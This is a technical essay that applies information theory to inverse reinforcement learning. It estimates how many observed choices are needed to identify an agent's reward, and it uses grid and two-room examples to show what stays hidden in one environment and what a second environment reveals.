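The closest published precedent for this calculation is about learning to talk. Futrell (2025), in *Language Learning as Codebreaking*, treats a child as a codebreaker. The key is the grammar and vocabulary of the language, the plaintext is what a speaker means, and the ciphertext is what the child hears. Futrell defines the leakage of an utterance as

L = I[S:K | C] = H[S | C] − H[M | C],

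where S is the form of the utterance, K the key, M the meaning and C the context, such as an adult pointing at a ball. With the state as the context, the action as the form and the reward as the key, this is almost the formula for one step of a trajectory. The second term differs slightly. Futrell assumes that a language gives each meaning its own form, so for someone who knows the language, uncertainty about the form is uncertainty about the meaning. A planner can turn many different chance events into the same action, and the version for rewards therefore keeps the entropy of the action itself.

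Futrell's learner never observes a meaning directly but has to know which meanings are likely. Similarly, an observer of a noisy agent has to know how often the agent errs. Futrell also points out two ways to make a language easier to learn. One is to restrict the grammars that learners consider, which lowers H[K], the numerator of Shannon's fraction. The other, which the paper pursues, is to raise the leakage, the denominator.

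In Futrell's simulations, the world consists of two or three weighted coins. In the three-coin version, the speaker reports how they landed with a string of three letters, each an *a* or a *b*. There are eight outcomes and eight strings, so the learner begins with 40,320 equally likely languages, or 15.3 bits of uncertainty, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each report. A report carried 2.8 of a possible 3 bits when the coins landed heads 51%, 61% and 71% of the time, and 1.3 bits when they landed heads 79%, 89% and 99% of the time. The learner's uncertainty fell faster with the second, more predictable set. If the coins all had the same weight, the learner could never work out which letter stood for which coin.

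Dividing 15.3 bits by the redundancy gives about 9 reports for the predictable coins and 92 for the others. The second figure is far too low. One of those coins lands heads 51% of the time, so each toss gives only 0.0003 bits of information about which letter means heads, and learning that one bit of the key takes at least 3,400 reports. Nearly all the redundancy comes from the other two coins. Blom's result about letters of nearly equal frequency describes the same problem in a substitution cipher.

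### Allowing for mistakes

For a noisy agent, a useful minimum has to allow for some errors, and Fano's inequality provides such a minimum. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest information-theoretic tool for showing what no algorithm can do and arguably still the most versatile.

Suppose an observer who has to choose among N candidates names the wrong one with probability P. Someone who knows the truth could correct the observer in two steps, first by revealing whether the guess was right and then, if it was wrong, by naming the right one of the other N − 1. The uncertainty left after the data cannot be larger than the information in those two messages:

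H(R | data) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(N − 1),

where h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. For 1,024 candidates and a 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 0.79 bits. The choices must therefore leak at least 9.21 bits, which takes 18 choices from the 90% diner and 318 from the 60% diner. Accepting one error in twenty lowers the minimum by less than a tenth. The inequality also limits what an observer can do with less data. Ten choices by the 90% diner leak at most 5.3 bits, and anyone who names a reward on that basis, by any method, is wrong at least 37% of the time on average.

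In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) used Fano's inequality to prove that an observer needs on the order of n log n samples in an environment with n states. Their proof amounts to Shannon's division. They construct n problems, each with its own reward function, so the uncertainty is log n. The problems are so alike that the information from each observed step is only on the order of 1/n, and dividing the uncertainty by this information gives n log n. In simulations with seven states and seven actions, five standard algorithms succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below a bound of this type.

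Their observer, however, has to estimate the transition probabilities from the trajectories, and the leaked information is about where actions lead. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same inequality to samples from an unknown environment and obtains a bound that grows with the square of the number of states. Neither result gives the number of choices an observer needs when the environment is already known.

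### Rewards that are real numbers

The diner's tastes came from a finite list. When the parameters of a reward function can be any real numbers, H(R) and H(R)/D are both infinite unless the observer accepts an approximate answer.

Under Amin and Singh's definition, an algorithm identifies a reward to within ε if its estimate is off by at most ε in every state, when equivalent rewards are counted as the same. They let the algorithm give any answer when the agent is indifferent to everything, because such an agent may behave in any way, including the way an agent with real goals would.

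Suppose a reward function has d parameters, each between 0 and 1, and the observer wants each to within about ε. Dividing each range into steps of size ε gives (1/ε)ᵈ candidates, and if they are equally likely,

H(R) ≈ d log₂(1/ε).

Specifying a weight for each of the helicopter pilot's 24 features to the nearest hundredth takes 159 bits. At 0.53 bits per choice, the minimum is about 300 choices. Another decimal place for every weight adds 80 bits, or 150 choices, so by this estimate ten times the precision raises the minimum by only half.

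The bound is correct, but identifying a softmax agent's reward takes far more choices than it suggests. To distinguish two nearly identical rewards, the observer needs a choice where they favour different options, and those options must be nearly equal in value. A softmax agent picks between such options with nearly equal probability. The information leaked per choice falls with the square of the difference between the rewards, so each further choice reveals less as the observer gets closer to the true reward.

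Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, describe the resulting slowdown for data of any kind. They study how much the past of a series reveals about its future. When a model with finitely many parameters produces the series, this information grows only as the logarithm of the amount of data, in proportion to the number of parameters. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* gives the formula, which for d parameters and n observations is (d/2) log n. Setting (d/2) log₂ n equal to the d log₂(1/ε) bits required gives

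n ≈ 1/ε².

An accuracy of one hundredth therefore takes on the order of 10,000 observations instead of 300, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many. With 24 parameters, one more observation after the first 10,000 adds about 0.002 bits.

The same rate appears in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study agents that benefit from keeping their choices random, with rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They prove that the total squared error in the weights falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of trajectories. They also use Fano's inequality to show that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better if the environment is deterministic and the true reward has the assumed form. This limit holds even if the observer starts with a good approximation, as expected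 if the last stage of the search is the slow one.

The measure of error counts changes in the reward weights more heavily when they affect behaviour strongly, so the estimate of a weight that hardly affects behaviour may still be far off. The result also assumes that every change in the weights alters behaviour at least slightly. If some changes do not, the result applies only to the part of the reward that can be inferred from behaviour.

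### Where the list of candidates comes from

The designer of a cipher knows how many keys there are, and a careful sender picks one at random. Nobody picks an agent's reward at random from a known list, so H(R) and the amount of behaviour needed both depend on what the observer assumes about the agent in advance. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes a similar point about learning an environment. An agent that will play one of K known arcade games has at most log K bits to learn, but for a robot that might have to operate in any physical setting, the number of bits is typically infinite or extremely large.

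Counting parameters gives an upper limit on the number of bits needed to specify a reward. Joshi and colleagues consider rewards computed by a neural network and allow 32 bits per parameter, so a network with a million parameters needs at most 32 million bits. The true figure is probably lower, because many parameter settings compute the same function, but nobody knows by how much.

How the rewards of different outcomes are related matters as much as how many outcomes there are. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about a designer's true reward must go into the objective of a very capable AI system to avoid catastrophic results. If the information comes from a record of people's choices, the record must hold at least that many bits. In their main theorem the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that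 learning the value of one reveals nothing about any other. Their lower bound is then

(1/p) × KL(v ‖ u).

Here p is the highest probability with which the system could bring about any single outcome, v is the performance required, and u is roughly what the system would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. KL measures, in bits, how different a coin that lands heads with probability v is from one that lands heads with probability u. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits. A person who is right 90% of the time would have to make at least 4.4 million two-way choices to supply that many bits.

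Much of that total comes from the assumption of independence. People who dislike one kind of power cut usually dislike others, and an observer who knows this can learn about many outcomes from one choice. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The relevant probability is then the chance of reaching any outcome in the group, which may be much higher. They doubt that it would be high enough to make the task manageable, and argue that grouping similar outcomes changes little if they tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

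Unequal probabilities reduce H(R) too. If the observer gives one of the diner's 1,024 possible tastes a probability of one half and divides the rest evenly, the entropy drops from 10 bits to 6, and the minimum for a 90% diner drops from 19 choices to 12. That minimum averages over very different cases. The observer needs little evidence if the favoured taste is correct, but if it is wrong, the evidence must overcome prior odds of about a thousand to one favouring it over the true taste.

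Leaving the true reward off the list is a more serious error. The remaining uncertainty still falls towards zero, because one of the wrong candidates usually predicts the agent's choices better than the rest, and with enough data the observer becomes sure that this candidate is the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's upper bound on the error covers this situation, and under it the estimate converges on the best available approximation at the same d/n rate. H(R)/D estimates how much data the observer needs to settle on one candidate, which is the true reward only if the true reward was on the list.

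### Learning to act without learning the reward

Several recent results concern how many demonstrations a learner needs to perform about as well as the demonstrator. They contain the logarithm of the number of possible rewards, but they are not unicity distances.

Joshi and colleagues consider a learner that answers a series of questions. After each answer it sees one correct answer from a demonstrator, but it never finds out whether its own was correct. The learner has a finite list of reward functions, each of which marks every answer right or wrong, and gives each a weight of 1. Its method has three steps:

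1. Give the answer that has the most total weight behind it.
2. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, discard every reward function that marks it wrong.
3. Double the weight of every remaining reward function that marks the learner's own answer wrong.

The total weight never rises, because the learner always chooses the answer with the most weight. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward function. With 1,024 candidates the total starts at 1,024, so the learner can make at most ten mistakes, however many questions it faces. A simple majority vote among the surviving candidates can make more than 500 mistakes on an unfavourable list of the same length.

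Ten is also the number of bits in the hidden reward, but a learner can answer correctly from the start without ever finding out which reward is true. In the example with two possible answers, answering 0 every time is correct under both reward functions.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, extend this work to imperfect demonstrators and to learners that may give several answers and receive the score of the best one. For a list of N reward functions and a permitted shortfall of ε below the demonstrator's average score, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case, leaving aside a term for the chance of failure, is on the order of

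- (log N)/ε² for a learner that gives one answer;
- (log N)/(ε log k) for a learner that gives k answers, with k at least 2.

The first formula has ε² for the same reason that a 60% diner's preferences are hard to infer. Suppose only one of two answers is correct, and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. A learner restricted to one answer has to detect that slight preference, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. A learner allowed two answers can give both and needs no demonstrations. The benefit of allowing more than two answers is less robust. If the learner must match the demonstrator under every reward function on the list at once, and to high accuracy, the log N term is no longer divided by log k.

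The lower bounds in that paper apply to specially constructed lists of each length, so log N describes the worst case and many lists will be easier. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studies a related setting where the learner can also experiment in the environment. It proves that a number of demonstrations proportional to log N is enough, but its lower bound does not contain the log N factor, so whether a longer list of rewards requires more demonstrations in that setting is still open.

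## One agent watched perfectly in one environment: what never shows

A robot can move up, down, left or right on a four-by-four grid. Each cell has its own reward, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. The observer knows the environment, and knows that the robot is optimal and breaks ties by a fixed rule, so its policy is one action per cell. The observer has also watched for long enough, from enough starting points, to know what the robot does in every cell, which is the most that watching one agent in one environment can reveal.

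### A ceiling of 32 bits

With four actions in each of 16 cells there are 4¹⁶ = 2³² possible policies, so the policy holds at most 32 bits. If each cell's reward is a number with 8 bits of precision, and all combinations are equally likely, the reward function holds 128 bits. The reward determines the policy, so

H(R) − H(R | policy) = H(policy) ≤ 32 bits,

and at least 96 bits stay hidden however long the observer watches. By the bound that Beauchemin and Brassard proved for keys, an average of at least 2⁹⁶ − 1 spurious rewards fit the policy, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

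Shannon's formula, H(R)/D, gives 64 steps, because anyone who knows the reward can predict the robot's every action, which makes the redundancy D the full 2 bits per step. That is correct as a minimum, but in this case no number of steps is enough. When the robot first acts in a cell, the observer may learn up to 2 bits. On later visits the observer already knows what the robot will do, so the leakage is zero. At most 16 steps can therefore reveal anything, while the formula counts 2 bits for every step.

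The actual ceiling is below 32 bits, because in each corner two of the four moves run into a wall and leave the robot where it was, so the choice between them gives no information about which cells are rewarding. Allowing for this lowers the ceiling to 30.3 bits. A single run from one corner to the opposite one passes through seven cells, so an observer who sees only that run gets at most 14 bits. Specifying the rewards more precisely doesn't raise these ceilings. With 16 bits per cell, the reward function holds 256 bits, but the policy still holds no more than 32.

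### The rewards that fit an optimal agent

Ng and Russell's description of the rewards that fit a policy is a list of inequalities, which Komanduru and Honorio restate. Relabel the actions so that the agent's choice in every state is a₁. Write P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, P_a(i) for its row for state i, and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal if and only if

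(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state i and every other action a. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, meaning the expected discounted reward that the agent collects from there by following its policy. Each inequality therefore requires the agent's own action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one an alternative would lead to. The grid has 16 × 3 = 48 of these inequalities, and the rewards that satisfy all of them make up the feasible reward set.

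The set of rewards that fit the behaviour is a cone. Multiplying a reward that fits by any positive number gives another that fits, and so does adding two of them together. A reward that is the same in every cell always belongs to the set, because it makes every policy optimal. Adding a constant to a reward that fits also preserves the fit, so an optimal agent's behaviour never reveals the unit or the zero point of its reward. An observer who knew that the robot tossed a coin between equally good moves could at least rule out the constant rewards.

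A reward is even easier to fit to behaviour when it can depend on the action as well as the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that an observer can assign a positive reward to whatever the agent does in each state and zero to everything else. This fits any policy, and it implies that the agent does each thing for its own sake.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a recipe for every reward of this kind. With a discount factor added and time indices left out, it reads

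r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − A(s,a),

where s′ is the next state, V can be any function of the state, and A is a penalty of any size, zero or more, on the actions that the agent never takes. In the grid this leaves 16 values and 48 penalties to choose freely. That makes 64 free numbers, as many as there are combinations of cell and action. Perfect knowledge of an optimal agent's policy cuts regions away from the space of possible rewards, but it doesn't fix a single one of the 64 dimensions.

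### What a softmax agent adds

Noise in the agent's choices made rewards slower to infer when the list of candidates was finite. But in the long run it helps the observer, because how often an agent picks the worse of two actions shows how much worse that action is.

Cao and colleagues' main theorem is about a softmax agent that also gains something from keeping its choices random. A number λ sets the size of this gain and plays the part of 1/β. For such an agent

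λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the logarithm is natural. The theorem says that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the state whatsoever, exactly one reward produces that policy and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Half of the proof is rearrangement. If V equals v, the two equations above leave no other choice for r. The other half has to show that v really is the value function for this r. Let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy in each state. Substituting r into the equation for the agent's value gives

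exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s′)]),

where the sum runs over actions. The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed exp(γ max g). In the state where g is largest, this means that max g ≤ γ max g, and since γ is less than one, max g cannot be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. The discrepancy is therefore zero everywhere.

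Since v can be any function of the state, the policy determines the reward only up to the choice of v. Cao and colleagues explain that the policy shows how much better one action is than another in total, but not how much of that difference comes from reward now and how much from reward later.

Counting dimensions gives the same answer. A reward that depends on state and action has |S||A| unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves |S| numbers undetermined. In the grid, the policy determines 48 of the 64 numbers and leaves 16. The count is the same for the softmax agent of the earlier examples, which gets no reward for acting randomly. Its policy determines how far each action's value falls below that of the best action, but not the value of the best action in each state.

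| Reward in the 16-cell grid | Hidden if the agent is optimal | Hidden if the agent is softmax |
|---|---|---|
| One number per cell (128 bits) | At least 96 bits | One constant, about 8 bits |
| One number per cell and action (512 bits) | At least 480 bits | 16 numbers, about 128 bits |

The entries in the last column use 8 bits for each undetermined number and apply to an observer who knows λ. The upper entry relies on another result, about rewards that don't depend on the action.

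### One behaviour, three motives

A two-room example shows what the free function of the state means in practice. A robot is in room A or room B and has two buttons. "Stay" keeps it where it is, and "switch" takes it to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9. The table lists the reward for pressing each button under three reward functions.

| Room and button | Likes being in B | Cares about entering and leaving B | Dislikes being in B |
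|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B, switch | 1 | −9 | −19 |

The robot goes to B and stays there under all three reward functions. In each room, the better button's total value is exactly 0.9 higher than the other's, so a softmax robot with β = 2 presses it 86% of the time under any of the three.

The second and third columns come from the first by potential shaping. Choose a number Φ for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. In the table Φ(A) is 0 throughout, while Φ(B) is 0, 10 and 20 in turn. Staying in B, for instance, becomes worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 in the second column. Over a whole run the additions cancel:

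[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total change depends only on where the robot starts, so it cannot affect any choice between two courses of action from the same state.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. A designer can therefore use shaping to guide a learning agent without changing its goal, but an observer has a harder time identifying the reward. Replacing one v by another in Cao and colleagues' formula is the same as shaping with the difference between them, so for a softmax agent in a single environment, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. An optimal agent leaves this ambiguity and much more. The rewards in the three columns represent very different motives. A robot with the third reward dislikes every moment in B and stays only because leaving would be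 worse.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

In the button table, only the first column gives both buttons in a room the same reward. An observer who assumes that the robot's reward depends only on the room can therefore rule out the other two columns, along with every other shaped version except those that add a constant.

When a reward ignores the action, comparing two actions in the same state cancels the immediate reward, so the ratio of their probabilities gives the difference in value between the two states they lead to. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. If chains of links connect all the states, the observer can work out every difference in value, which gives v up to a constant, and the theorem then gives the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a softmax agent in a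 deterministic environment. The condition also covers random environments if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. The 16-cell grid meets the condition, so the upper right entry in the table of hidden bits is a single constant.

The observer can also partly test the assumption that the reward depends only on the room. If it does, the robot should prefer the better button equally strongly in both rooms. If the robot pressed "switch" 86% of the time in A but "stay" only 60% in B, no such reward would fit, and the observer would know that the reward also depended on the action or that the model of the robot was wrong.

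A known end to the run can also remove the ambiguity, even for rewards that depend on the action. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies softmax agents of Cao and colleagues' type that act for a fixed number of steps in a deterministic environment, with a reward that doesn't change over time. Each run then occurs with a probability exponential in its total reward, so the relative frequency of two runs from the same start reveals the difference between their totals. Each run's total is the sum of the rewards along it, which gives a set of linear equations. If the agent can make enough different runs, these equations have only one solution, apart from a constant.

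This does not contradict the theorem for endless runs. When a run stops after T steps, shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run ends. In the two-room example, the robot's behaviour at the last step shows which reward it has. If it is rewarded for being in B, no time remains to collect that reward after the last press, so the buttons in A are equally good and it presses each half the time. With the second reward, it still gains 9 by switching, so it almost always does. The argument holds only if the observer knows when the run ends and knows that the robot knows this too. It also fails if the reward may change from step to step, as Cao and colleagues show.

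Kim and colleagues prove that, when every part of the environment is reachable from every other, behaviour identifies the reward function provided that the run is long enough and the environment does not force the agent into a fixed rhythm. A robot on a chessboard that had to move one square at every step would fail the second condition, because it would alternate between black and white. Raising the reward of every black square by 1 and lowering that of every white square by 1/γ would not change its choices. A single square where it could stand still would break the rhythm. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists studying what a mouse wants to build a maze in which the mouse can stay put.

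A longer run does not help, however, if actions have little influence on events. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so the agent picks its actions at random whether one state is worth far more than the others or all are worth the same.

### What the published sample bounds measure

Several papers state how many samples inverse reinforcement learning needs, but these numbers are not unicity distances. Most of the samples are used to learn the environment, and an algorithm can meet the papers' criteria for success without finding the true reward.

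The most precise of these bounds, in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is for the whole feasible set of an optimal agent. The observer may query any state, action and time step, and each query returns a next state and the expert's action. The estimate counts as accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set has a reward within ε of it in the estimated set, and the other way round. With rewards between −1 and 1, S states, A actions, H steps and a permitted chance of failure δ, the number of samples needed in the worst case is on the order of

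(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

with H² in place of H³ if the transition probabilities don't change over time. A simple strategy of sampling everything equally often achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors.

The main version of the result assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy, so all the samples go towards estimating transition probabilities. In the hardest unchanging environments with 16 states, four actions and 20 steps, the lower bound is about 25,000 samples for an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and 97% confidence. An appendix adds the samples needed to learn the policy. If the expert takes each action it uses at least a quarter of the time, the lower bound for that part is only about 49 samples, and it does not grow as ε shrinks. The observer only has to find out which actions an optimal expert ever takes, because how often it takes them carries no information about the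 reward.

An observer who already knows the environment, as Shannon's cryptanalyst knows the cipher, doesn't need the data for learning it, which is the larger share. A finite amount of data is then enough to determine the feasible set exactly. But for the 16-cell grid, that set still contains the constant rewards and every other reward that satisfies the 48 inequalities.

Komanduru and Honorio's bound of n log n is about a single reward. They count an estimate as successful if the expert's policy is clearly optimal for it, because if bare optimality were enough, a reward of zero everywhere would succeed. Their theorem assumes two actions, rewards that depend only on the state, and a reward of fixed total size under which the expert's action beats the alternative by some margin β in every state. The expert's policy is the same in all the problems they construct, so the data only help the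 observer identify the problem, and any reward that meets the success criterion for that problem is as good as the true one.

Assumptions that shrink the feasible set can also make it more sensitive to errors in the observer's estimate of the environment. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with rewards that depend only on the state. An expert prefers an action that reaches one of two states slightly more often than the alternative does, so that state seems better to the observer. If the observer slightly underestimates that probability, the other state seems better instead. However small the error in the probabilities, the estimated set can differ from the true one by at least 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. If rewards can also depend on actions, a small error in the estimated environment causes only a small error in the set. Assuming that the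 reward depends only on the state is therefore safest when the observer knows the environment well.

### When the hidden part matters

An observer may not need the part of the reward that stays hidden. If two rewards never lead to different behaviour, the choice between them may seem not to matter. Skalse and colleagues make the question precise by comparing sources of data with later uses of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every change to the reward that leaves the data unaffected also leaves that use unaffected.

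This condition holds if the goal is to reproduce a softmax agent's behaviour in the same environment, because any reward that fits the policy gives back that policy when the same kind of agent follows it. It fails for optimal agents if the observer picks a constant reward, which makes every action equally good, so an agent following it need not copy the expert. The condition also fails if the goal is to explain the agent's motives, as the three columns show.

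Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is the intermediate case, and many people who infer rewards want to do this. Suppose someone swaps the wiring of the two buttons, so that "stay" changes rooms and "switch" does nothing. Or suppose the robot becomes more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. In each case, an optimal robot would settle as follows.

| Situation | Likes being in B | Cares about entering and leaving B | Dislikes being in B |
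|---|---|---|---|
| Original rooms | B | B | B |
| Buttons swapped | B | A | A |
| Discount factor 0.99 | B | B | A |

After the swap, a robot with the second reward presses "switch" in A forever and collects 9 each time. With the third reward, greater patience alone changes what the robot does, because it now loses more reward over a long future in B than by exiting.

The swap has this effect only because the table attaches the rewards to buttons. If the robot gained 9 from arriving in B, the new wiring would not change where it settled, in line with Ng, Harada and Russell's result. In the original rooms, nobody could tell whether the reward came from pressing "switch" in A or from arriving in B, since one always led to the other. Cao and colleagues remark that letting the reward depend on the next state gains nothing in a fixed environment. Skalse and Abate do allow this dependence, and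 report that it reveals structure the earlier analyses do not capture.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will predict their behaviour badly. Cao and colleagues cite the critique as the reason to look for the agent's specific reward rather than any reward that fits its behaviour. Kim and colleagues give the example of a financial institution trying to predict how its customers will react to a different economic climate. Their reaction may depend on the part of the reward that had no effect on their past behaviour.

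### Choosing one reward from the set

An observer who has to act must still choose a reward function from the feasible set, but cannot tell from the data which one is right, just as a codebreaker cannot tell from the ciphertext which message in one class of a pure cipher was sent.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into three groups. The first picks any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. The second plans for the least favourable reward in the set of those that fit, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. The third, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer, averages over the set. The average depends on how the observer weights the rewards, and they show that the usual choice, treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely, can make some policies more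 likely than others. They replace it with a weighting under which every deterministic policy is equally likely. In the 16-cell grid, this would raise the information in the policy to the full 32 bits.

Under their weighting, the average reward, or centroid, for an optimal agent is 1 for each action the agent takes in the states it visits and 0 for every other action in those states. For the softmax agent in Cao and colleagues' theorem, it is log π(a|s), up to scale. Planning with either centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

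An observer can find the optimal agent's centroid exactly from a finite amount of data. In the grid, 58 trajectories are enough for 95% confidence if each is long enough and has at least a 10% chance of passing through any given cell that the robot ever visits. The centroid only summarises the policy and contains no information beyond it, so the reward itself still has no such threshold. The centroid for an optimal agent is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues list as fitting any policy at all. The softmax version of the centroid is what their formula gives when v is zero everywhere, which treats the agent as if it never looked ahead.

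The method can give odd results when the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli test it on a ten-by-ten grid in which the arrow actions reverse direction, so that "left" moves right. The resulting policies repeat the expert's actions as far as possible, which is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions, but less so if it was trying to reach a place. In the two rooms with swapped buttons, a robot that followed the centroid would settle in A, although the robot that likes B would settle in B. Lazzati and Metelli offer their weighting as a compromise for an observer with no other information, and do not claim that it describes how real rewards arise.

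*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes several imperfect demonstrators and looks for the reward that puts their average performance as far as possible above that of a baseline policy, such as acting at random, which the observer assumes is much worse. This eliminates constant rewards, under which every policy performs equally well. The method cannot choose between shaped versions of the same reward, because shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount over endless runs from the same start. All three rewards for the two rooms would therefore tie, and only the additional constraints that the method allows could separate them.

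*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that either few of the reward's values differ from zero or the values follow a small number of patterns. How much this helps depends on the size of the environment. In the two rooms, six rewards with two non-zero values out of four fit the robot's behaviour, and none with fewer does. One of the six gives 1 for being in B, and another gives −1 for being in A. In the 16-cell grid, an observer can normally shape a reward so that 16 of its 64 values become zero. A true reward that was zero except in one cell would have 60 zeros and would probably stand out. But if the agent cared a little about many things, the same assumption would lead the observer to a simpler, wrong reward that fitted equally well.

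## The same agent watched in several environments: how a finite threshold returns

The three rewards for the two rooms produce different behaviour once something about the rooms changes. The table gives the chance that a softmax robot with β = 2 presses "switch" in room A.

| Situation | Likes being in B | Cares about entering and leaving B | Dislikes being in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rooms, discount factor 0.9 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
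| Buttons swapped | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 88% | 54% | 17% |

With the higher discount factor, a few dozen presses would usually be enough to tell the three robots apart.

Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged because it balances reward now against reward later, and that balance depends on the discount factor. The second reward adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first, with a potential of 10 in B. At a discount factor of 0.99, the addition would have to be 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to leave behaviour unchanged, so it is too small by 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 on every step that ends in B. This shortfall nearly cancels the reward of 1 for being there, and the robot becomes almost indifferent between the rooms. For the third reward the shortfall is 1.8, so the robot avoids B.

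### Two environments for a softmax agent

The second theorem in Cao and colleagues' paper gives the general condition. By their first theorem, the policy π in one environment determines the reward up to an unknown function v of the state. A second environment, with policy π̃ and discount factor γ̃, determines the same reward up to another unknown function ṽ. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

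[v(s) − γE[v(s′)]] − [ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)]] = λ log π̃(a|s) − λ log π(a|s),

where Ẽ averages over next states in the second environment. The observer knows the right-hand side for every state and action. That makes |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, and anyone who can solve them for v also has the reward.

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every s and a

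holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that would not affect the agent's behaviour in one of the environments. The condition therefore means that no change to the reward goes unnoticed in both, except adding a constant. If it holds, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, unless no reward fits both of them, in which case one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

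The original rooms and the rooms with swapped buttons meet the condition. Let x be w(B) − w(A) and y be w̃(B) − w̃(A). Comparing the two buttons in one room gives x = −y, and comparing "stay" in B with "stay" in A gives 0.1x = 1.9y. Both equations hold only if x and y are zero.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. With real data, some pairs of environments are much more useful than others. After the swap, a robot with the second reward presses "stay" in A about once in 10¹⁵ presses, and one with the third reward about once in 10³⁰. These probabilities differ, as the theorem requires, but nobody would ever observe the difference. Environments that are too similar also provide little evidence. If the discount factor rose only to 0.91, the first two robots would press "switch" 86% and 83% of the time, and each press would give about a hundredth of the evidence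 it gives at 0.99. Cao and colleagues similarly note that the solution to their equations can be very sensitive to small errors in the estimated policies.

Swapping the buttons does not help if the robot's reward might depend on which room it arrives in, because the observer then cannot detect shaping in any environment with the same discount factor. The observer has to change the discount factor instead. An experimenter can effectively lower it by ending the run at each step with a known probability.

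### A test for any number of experts

Cao and colleagues' definition is hard to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the left-hand side of the equations as a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns, and prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For the two rooms, the matrix is four by four and must have rank 3. They also tested 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed.

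When only the discount factor changes, the test reduces to the condition under which a single softmax agent reveals a reward that doesn't depend on the action. The 16-cell grid meets that condition, so if the reward has one number per cell and action, watching the robot at two discount factors leaves one number undetermined instead of 16.

The chessboard robot from the previous case, which must move to a square of the other colour at every step, fails the test. A bonus for black squares adds the same amount to every course of action from a given start, whatever the discount factor or arrangement of walls.

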